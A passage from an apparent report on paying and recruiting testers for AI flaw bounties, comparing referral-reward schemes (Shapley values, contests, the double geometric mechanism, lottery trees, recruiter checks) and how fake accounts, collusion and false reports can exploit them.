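Suppose each distinct flaw is worth $1,000. Ana finds four and Ben finds six, including two of hers, so together they find eight. The Shapley value pays each tester the average of what they add when they come first and when they come second. Ana adds four flaws if she comes first and two if she comes second, so she gets $3,000. Ben gets $5,000. But Ana would have earned $4,000 alone, so she has a reason not to invite him. *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (2020) explains that the Shapley value treats everyone alike, although some people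 took part only because others invited them.

One modification counts Ben's findings only after Ana has joined. If Ana joins first, each gets credit for four flaws. If Ben joins first, he gets credit for none, and Ana gets credit for all eight when she joins.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't invite Ben | $4,000 | – |
| Ordinary Shapley value | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Ben counts only after Ana | $6,000 | $2,000 |

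Ana now gains $2,000 by inviting Ben, but he gets $2,000 for six flaws, and he would earn $5,000 if he could join directly. The finder's share shrinks further in a longer chain. If four people pass on the invitation and only the fifth finds anything, each of the five gets a fifth of the finding's value. Both versions also pay out the full value of the findings, so the sponsor gains nothing unless it scales the payments down.

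The approach suits data collection better. *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2019) combines a modified Shapley value with entropy, a measure of how much information a dataset contains, so that redundant data earns nothing extra. This gives people a reason to share all their data and invite others, and the buyer never pays more than the data is worth. A sponsor could use this method to collect attack prompts for training a classifier. Contributors who already have the prompts don't need to be paid for a long search. But as with novelty pay, prompts that look different may exploit the same weakness.

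### Contests

In a contest, everyone does the work before anyone knows who won, so the sponsor can't compare prices and hire one person. It can still judge a recruiter as though the people she invited had not entered.

Microsoft's contest offered prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Suppose Ana would come second in a contest with these prizes, but if she invites Ben, he will win and push her into third place. If the sponsor ranks her as if Ben had not entered, she still gets $3,000. Ben gets $4,000, the person now in second place gets $3,000 and the person in fourth gets $1,000, so the total rises from $10,000 to $11,000.

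The extra cost can be much larger. Suppose five people join in a chain, each inviting the next, where each is better than the one before and all are better than everyone else. All five would rank first by this method, and the sponsor would owe them $20,000. VCG is expensive for the same reason, and capping the total would again give people a reason not to invite friends.

### Side deals and later jobs

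The proofs for the information diffusion mechanism assume that participants don't pay each other. In the first example, Ana could give Cai $200 to ask for $3,500 instead of $5,000. Ben would still get the job, but his pay would fall to $3,500 and Ana's would rise to $4,500. Cai would risk little, since he wasn't going to get the job anyway.

A deal with Dev would hurt the sponsor. If he asks for $12,000 and the sponsor hasn't set a maximum below that, the total bill rises to $12,000 and Ana's share to $7,000, so she has $4,000 more to split with him. Zhang and Tang claim that their rule is safe from collusion, but they consider only deals between a recruiter and the people below her. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a broader definition and say that no earlier diffusion auction met it. A version of their lottery does meet it, but with a weaker guarantee on the seller's revenue. Even their definition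 treats a group's members as if they all valued the item equally.

Most of these models also cover a single job. After Ben's first contract the sponsor knows him, so Ana can't earn anything by introducing him again. If she expects a larger contract next year, she may wait until then to introduce him, just as a tester may hold back a flaw for a contest that pays more. The sponsor could discourage this by promising Ana a share of Ben's later contracts for a limited time.

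Several sponsors may also want the same person. Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel (2025), in *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions*, write that earlier work had not explored how sellers compete for buyers through a network. In their model, someone who receives offers from two sellers invites her friends only to the higher-paying seller's auction. If AI companies behaved like these sellers, each might have to raise its referral rewards to match the others.

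Proofs also don't show how people behave. Li and colleagues rely on proofs, Guo and colleagues add simulations, and Zhang and Tang compare the rules on one invented network. None of them tested whether a real person in Ana's position would see that introducing Cai is worth $3,000 to her. In the peer-prediction experiment with sweets, which used a much simpler game, many players settled on a dishonest strategy even though honesty was an equilibrium. A sponsor that wanted to use the information diffusion mechanism would at least have to show people worked examples.

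### What suits a bounty

The information diffusion mechanism suits a sponsor that wants to hire one person for a defined job, such as two weeks of testing by a Tamil specialist, provided the sponsor can vet the candidates and considers them roughly equal. A standing bounty is different because many people search at once, nobody names a price, and the sponsor learns what the work is worth only when a report arrives.

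A fixed referral bonus on top of the finder's reward is probably the better choice for a bounty. It will sometimes be too high or too low, but Ana can understand it, and she earns it even if Ben is her only contact.

The sponsor should be careful about judging Ana as though Ben had not taken part. In a bounty, that would mean paying her in full for a flaw he reported first, so any two friends could collect twice for one discovery.

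## Fake recruits and false reports in referral chains

A referral reward depends on the sponsor's record of who recruited whom, and anyone can change that record by opening a second account. Suppose a sponsor applies the halving rule with a budget of $10,000 per flaw. Ana recruits Ben, who finds a flaw. He earns $5,000 and she earns $2,500. But Ben could instead open a second account through his own referral link and report the flaw from there. The second account would get $5,000 as the finder, his first account would get $2,500 as its recruiter, and Ana would get only $1,250.

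| Fake recruits Ben adds | Ben | Ana | Sponsor pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 1 | $7,500 | $1,250 | $8,750 |
| 2 | $8,750 | $625 | $9,375 |
| 3 | $9,375 | $313 | $9,688 |

With m fake recruits, Ben earns:

$10,000 × (1 − 1/2^(m+1))

Ana can cheat in the same way by putting a fake account between herself and Ben. Her two accounts then earn $2,500 and $1,250, and Ben still gets his $5,000. Pickard and colleagues suggest that nobody managed this in the balloon hunt because it ended before people noticed the opportunity. People have much longer to notice it in a bounty that runs for years.

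A fixed bonus on top of the finder's reward has the same weakness. If the sponsor pays $10,000 to the finder and $1,000 to the direct recruiter, Ben can collect both and leave Ana with nothing. Paying the bonus only for a recruit's first valid finding doesn't help, because Ben can report each flaw from a new account and collect ten bonuses for ten flaws. The sponsor still gets real flaws, at a 10% surcharge, but Ana has no reason to recruit anyone if she expects her recruits to cut her out.

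### Paying less as the chain grows

The sponsor can remove Ben's profit by lowering the rewards in longer chains. Tang and Zhang (2023), in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, describe a rule of this kind, the double geometric mechanism. In the version below, each recruiter gets half as much as the next person down the chain, as under the halving rule, but the finder's reward falls by a third with every extra level:

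| People in the chain | Finder | Finder's recruiter | Next recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | – | – | $10,000 |
| 2 | $6,667 | $3,333 | – | $10,000 |
| 3 | $4,444 | $2,222 | $1,111 | $7,778 |

If Ana recruits Ben and he reports directly, he earns $6,667. If he reports through a fake recruit, his two accounts get $4,444 and $2,222, which is the same total apart from rounding. With two fakes, he earns only $5,185. Ana doesn't gain from a fake either.

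The rule disadvantages people who hear about the bounty late. In a chain of five, the finder gets $1,975 and the person who started the chain gets $123. Suppose Ben has a 20% chance of success and searching costs him $1,200. If he is second in the chain, his expected reward is $1,333, so searching is worthwhile. If he is third, it is only $889, so he doesn't search.

Tang and Zhang adapted this kind of rule from a 2011 paper by Emek and colleagues on multi-level marketing, where buyers earn money when others buy on their recommendation. Drucker and Fleischer proposed simpler rules for the same setting in 2012. According to *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (Zheng, Ge and colleagues, 2024), Emek and colleagues prevented fakes by rewarding each recruiter for the largest perfect binary tree below her, in which everyone above the bottom level has exactly two recruits.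 A chain of fakes adds nothing to such a tree. But accounts in a bounty are free, so Ana could create a whole tree of fakes unless the sponsor counted only accounts with a valid finding. If the sponsor did that, she would need two successful recruits to earn anything, and Ben might be her only good contact.

Rules that deter fake recruits can also encourage real people to pose as one person. Suppose Ana recruits Ben, Ben recruits Cai, and Cai finds a flaw. Under the double geometric mechanism, the three earn $7,778 in total. If Cai tells Ana about the flaw and she reports it as her own, the sponsor pays her $10,000, so the three have another $2,222 to share.

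Tang and Zhang prove that no rule can prevent both tricks if it pays everyone in chains of three or more. To deter fakes, the reward for one account must be at least the total for the two accounts that could replace it. Applying this condition twice shows that the reward must be at least the total for a chain of three, with the middle person's share counted twice. To stop three people from posing as one, the reward must be no more than the three shares counted once each. Both conditions can hold only if the middle person gets nothing. In the example, the group's $2,222 gain equals what Ben would have earned in the middle.

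A proposed compromise limits both the use of fake recruits and groups posing as one person. At one setting of its formula, one fake recruit raises a tester's earnings by 17% compared with having none, two raise them by only 3%, and three lower them. A group needs at least four people to gain by posing as one. However, even a finder with no recruiter gets only $6,667 of the $10,000 budget.

### Limiting the length of the chain

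Babaioff and colleagues designed their scheme for Bitcoin, where computers compete to authorise each payment and collect a fee. The owner of a computer that receives word of a payment therefore has a reason not to pass it on, just as Ana had a reason not to tell Ben about the bounty.

In one scheme, the sponsor sets a maximum chain length and pays nobody in a longer chain. For example, if the maximum is five people and the total reward is $10,000, each recruiter might get a flat $1,000 and the finder the rest. If Ben is the finder and is second in the chain, he earns $9,000. If he adds a fake recruit and reports through that account, he gets $8,000 as the finder and $1,000 as a recruiter, which is the same total.

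Ana could still double her referral reward by putting a fake between herself and her recruits. But the fake uses up one of the five places, so fewer people can join below her. Suppose the sponsor starts with 23 people, everyone can invite three others, and somebody is certain to find the flaw, with everyone who joins equally likely to find it first. If Ana is honest, 120 people join below her and she can expect about $47. If she adds a fake, only 39 real people join below her and she can expect about $33.

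This works only if Ana faces enough competition from outside her own branch. With few rivals, she would do better to keep the bounty to herself. In this example, the paper's formula requires 23 starting people. Babaioff and colleagues reduce this to 15, for chains of any length, by combining two versions of the scheme, but this can raise the expected cost by up to 50%.

They also assume that everyone can invite the same number of people and that each person can hear the news from only one recruiter. Even then, honesty is the best choice only for people who expect others to avoid bad strategies too. Babaioff and colleagues prove that once chains can reach three levels, no Sybil-proof scheme can guarantee that honest recruiting is the best choice regardless of what others do.

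The cut-off is the biggest drawback for a bounty, because the sixth person in the chain would get nothing for even the most serious flaw. Chains can grow that long, as MIT's deepest referral tree had 14 levels.

### Lotteries and fixed budgets

A sponsor can fix its costs in advance by raffling a single prize. Babaioff and colleagues mention a raffle by the travel company Expedia in which people improved their odds by recruiting friends. This gives people a reason to invent friends. In 2007, Douceur and Moscibroda proposed "lottery trees", in which a person's odds depend on what she and her recruits contribute, to encourage people to join peer-to-peer networks. Tang and Zhang describe the design as Sybil-proof.

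In a bounty, the contribution could be the number of valid findings, which a tester can't increase by splitting them among several accounts. But under a lottery most testers would receive nothing for their findings, which would put off anyone who needs a dependable income. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the work on lottery trees doesn't analyse how participants would respond to one another's strategies.

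Zheng and colleagues instead divide a fixed budget according to contributions. For example, if a sponsor has $10,000 and every tester submits ten equally valuable findings, the sponsor pretends to have contributed 20 findings itself. This keeps money in reserve for people who join later.

- The sponsor's three direct contacts bring the total to 50 findings. Each gets 10/50 of $10,000, or $2,000, which leaves $4,000.
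- Their three recruits bring the total to 80. Each gets 10/80 of $4,000, or $500, which leaves $2,500.
- Two further recruits bring the total to 100. Each gets 10/100 of $2,500, or $250.

Everyone except the direct contacts then gives 20% of this money to whoever invited them. A direct contact who alone recruited two people collects $100 from each and ends up with $2,200. Each recruit keeps $400, a fifth of the $2,000 a direct contact earned for the same work.

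The paper's theorems guarantee full protection against fake identities only when all of a tester's accounts appear to have the same recruiter, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that the mechanism prevents fake identities. If her accounts recruit one another, she can earn up to 1.25 times her honest reward when the referral share is 20%, and up to 2 times her honest reward when it is 50%.

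That limit applies only to fairly small contributors. With a 20% referral share, it covers a tester only if she contributes no more than about 12% as much as everyone else at her level and above combined, including the sponsor's pretend findings. In the example, each direct contact contributes 25% as much, so the limit doesn't apply to them, although Zheng and colleagues show that one kind of fake would lower their earnings. With a referral share of zero, the mechanism resists all fakes but no longer rewards recruiting.

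### What the sponsor can pay for credit

A theorem by Zanolini and Le helps explain why all these defences cost so much. It concerns contests in which people build on one another's work and name those who helped them. It applies to referrals only by analogy, but the analogy is close because in both cases the sponsor can't tell which accounts belong to the same person.

Suppose Ben names Ana as his recruiter and the sponsor pays her $1,000. If "Ana" is Ben's second account, he has made $1,000 by inventing her. The sponsor could cancel that profit by deducting $1,000 from Ben's reward whenever he names a recruiter. But if Ana is a real person, Ben would then lose $1,000 by being honest, so he would leave her out. The sponsor sees the same record in both cases and has to apply the same rule. To avoid both rewarding fake recruiters and penalizing honest reports, it has to pay Ana nothing.

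The sponsor can pay her something if lying is costly. Suppose Ben would lose an average of $200 for hiding a real recruiter and $300 for naming a fake one. The sponsor can deduct $200 from his reward, add $300 of its own, and give Ana $500. Ben then has no reason to hide her if she is real or to invent her if she isn't. Zanolini and Le prove that this is the most the sponsor can pay:

reward for being named ≤ cost of hiding a real recruiter + cost of naming a fake one

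The halving rule doesn't reduce Ben's reward when he names Ana as his recruiter, so it rewards him for inventing recruits. The other rules do reduce it. Under the double geometric mechanism, he earns $10,000 if he joins directly and $6,667 if he joins through Ana. Under Babaioff and colleagues' scheme, the amounts are $10,000 and $9,000. These rules work only if Ben can't join without a recruiter, as their models assume. In a public bounty, he could follow Ana's advice, sign up on the sponsor's website and keep the difference.

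These rules therefore suit invitation-only programmes better than public ones. If Ben needs Ana's link to get in, he would lose his whole reward by hiding her referral, so the sponsor can pay her out of that reward. But he may resent earning less than someone the sponsor invited directly would earn for the same flaw.

Zanolini and Le list four ways round their limit:

- penalise people who hide their debts to others
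- require a deposit for each person named
- verify the claims independently
- pay for something measurable instead

The last option is difficult even in their own contests. They suggest measuring how much a later improvement depends on an earlier one by removing the earlier one and rescoring the rest. When they tried this in a contest in mathematical proofs, none of the 24 later proofs they tested could be completed without the earlier work. A bounty sponsor has even less to measure, because it can't rerun Ben's search to see whether he would have joined without Ana.

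### Making recruiters check reports

Real recruits can also send false reports. In the balloon hunt, 124 of the 186 sightings the MIT team received were false, because of either mistakes or sabotage. In *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012) describe checking the sightings as the team's hardest and most time-consuming task, and probably the most decisive. The team had to contact people directly and judge whether the reported locations made sense.

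Naroditskiy and colleagues propose that recruiters check the reports of the people they invite. Ben sends his report to Ana, who can verify it at her own expense and drop it if it is false. If she passes on a false report, she pays a penalty. They give Ana this job because she decided to invite Ben and may be the only person able to question him. They don't penalise the recruiters above her, who never see the report. They don't penalise Ben either, because they treat false reports as honest mistakes that no fine would prevent.

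Ana will check a report if the penalty is greater than:

cost of checking ÷ share of reports that are false

If a check costs $100 and two-thirds of reports are false, as in the balloon hunt, the penalty has to exceed $150. If only a tenth are false, it has to exceed $1,000. More reliable reports require a higher penalty because Ana is less likely to get caught skipping the check.

The sponsor also has to make it worthwhile for her to take part. She earns a referral reward only when a report is true, so the reward has to be at least:

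cost of checking ÷ share of reports that are true

In the balloon hunt, that would be $300. If only one report in 20 is true, as was roughly the case for curl in 2025, it would be $2,000. Under the halving rule, Ana gets a quarter of each flaw's budget, so that budget would have to be at least $8,000.

Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that the halving rule is the cheapest way to split the reward in their model. If everyone passes a share x of what they receive to their own recruiter, the finder's recruiter receives x of the budget and keeps x(1 − x). This reaches its maximum of a quarter when x is one half. Varying the share from one level to the next can't guarantee more than a quarter at every level.

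But the halving rule also rewards fake recruits, which undermine the checking. If Ben reports through a second account, he is the recruiter responsible for checking his own report. Naroditskiy and colleagues acknowledge that one group could control a whole referral path, and say that somebody outside the path would probably have to do the checking. The sponsor would also need a deposit from each recruiter.

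Having recruiters check reports raises further problems in a bounty. Ana could claim Ben's flaw as her own, since under the halving rule she would earn $5,000 for reporting it herself and only $2,500 for confirming his report. The sponsor can prevent this by recording his report before she sees it. She may also lack the skill to check it, especially if the sponsor paid her to find people who know things she doesn't. In a biology programme, sending her the report would also spread dangerous answers that the sponsor wants to keep secret.

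A sponsor could get some of the benefit without showing recruiters any reports by suspending Ana's referral link if too few of her recruits' reports are valid. This would give her a reason to invite people carefully. Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that a damaged reputation could replace fines when people expect to keep working together. The sponsor should suspend the link only after her recruits have submitted a fair number of reports, or Ana will avoid inviting people with unusual ideas.

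None of this deters people who want the search to fail. Naroditskiy and colleagues mention an attack on a University of California, San Diego team that had recruited a crowd for DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge, a contest to piece together shredded documents. According to the title of a press release they cite, sabotage "derailed" the team's effort. A saboteur who hopes to help a rival doesn't mind losing a referral reward. Naroditskiy and colleagues leave such people out of their model, though they note that a large enough payment for the truth could win over someone with a limited interest in lying. In a bounty, a tester might similarly flood a rival's queue with false reports to delay the decision on a flaw they have both found.

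### What identity checks can and can't do

If the sponsor can verify that each account belongs to a different person, it can use much simpler rules. Ben can no longer pose as his own recruiter, so the sponsor can pay a fixed $1,000 bonus without reducing Ben's reward. Pickard and colleagues suggest certified addresses, reputation ratings and criminal prosecution as defences against fake recruits.

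Identity checks can also discourage or exclude honest testers. Some testers use pseudonyms to protect their privacy or because they fear a lawsuit. Others may not have documents that the sponsor accepts. A stranger who has found one flaw by chance may not want to hand over a passport to report it. The sponsor may have hoped to reach these very people through referrals.

The sponsor can limit the damage by accepting reports from anyone and checking identities only before it pays a reward. Few testers ever earn one, so it would have few people to check, only the finder and those who claim a referral reward for that finding. A platform could do these checks for the sponsor and confirm that the accounts belong to different people without revealing their names. Private biology programmes already vet everyone they admit, so a referral bonus there would need little extra checking.

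Even perfect identity checks can't show that a referral really happened. Ben can ask his sister to open an account, sign up through her link and share the $1,000 with her. Both are real people, and the sponsor can't know that she told him nothing new. Identity checks raise the cost of faking a referral from nothing to whatever an accomplice demands. If Ben's sister will do it for $100, a $1,000 bonus is still tempting, while a $100 bonus isn't. But $100 may also be too little to persuade Ana to spend an evening recruiting Ben.
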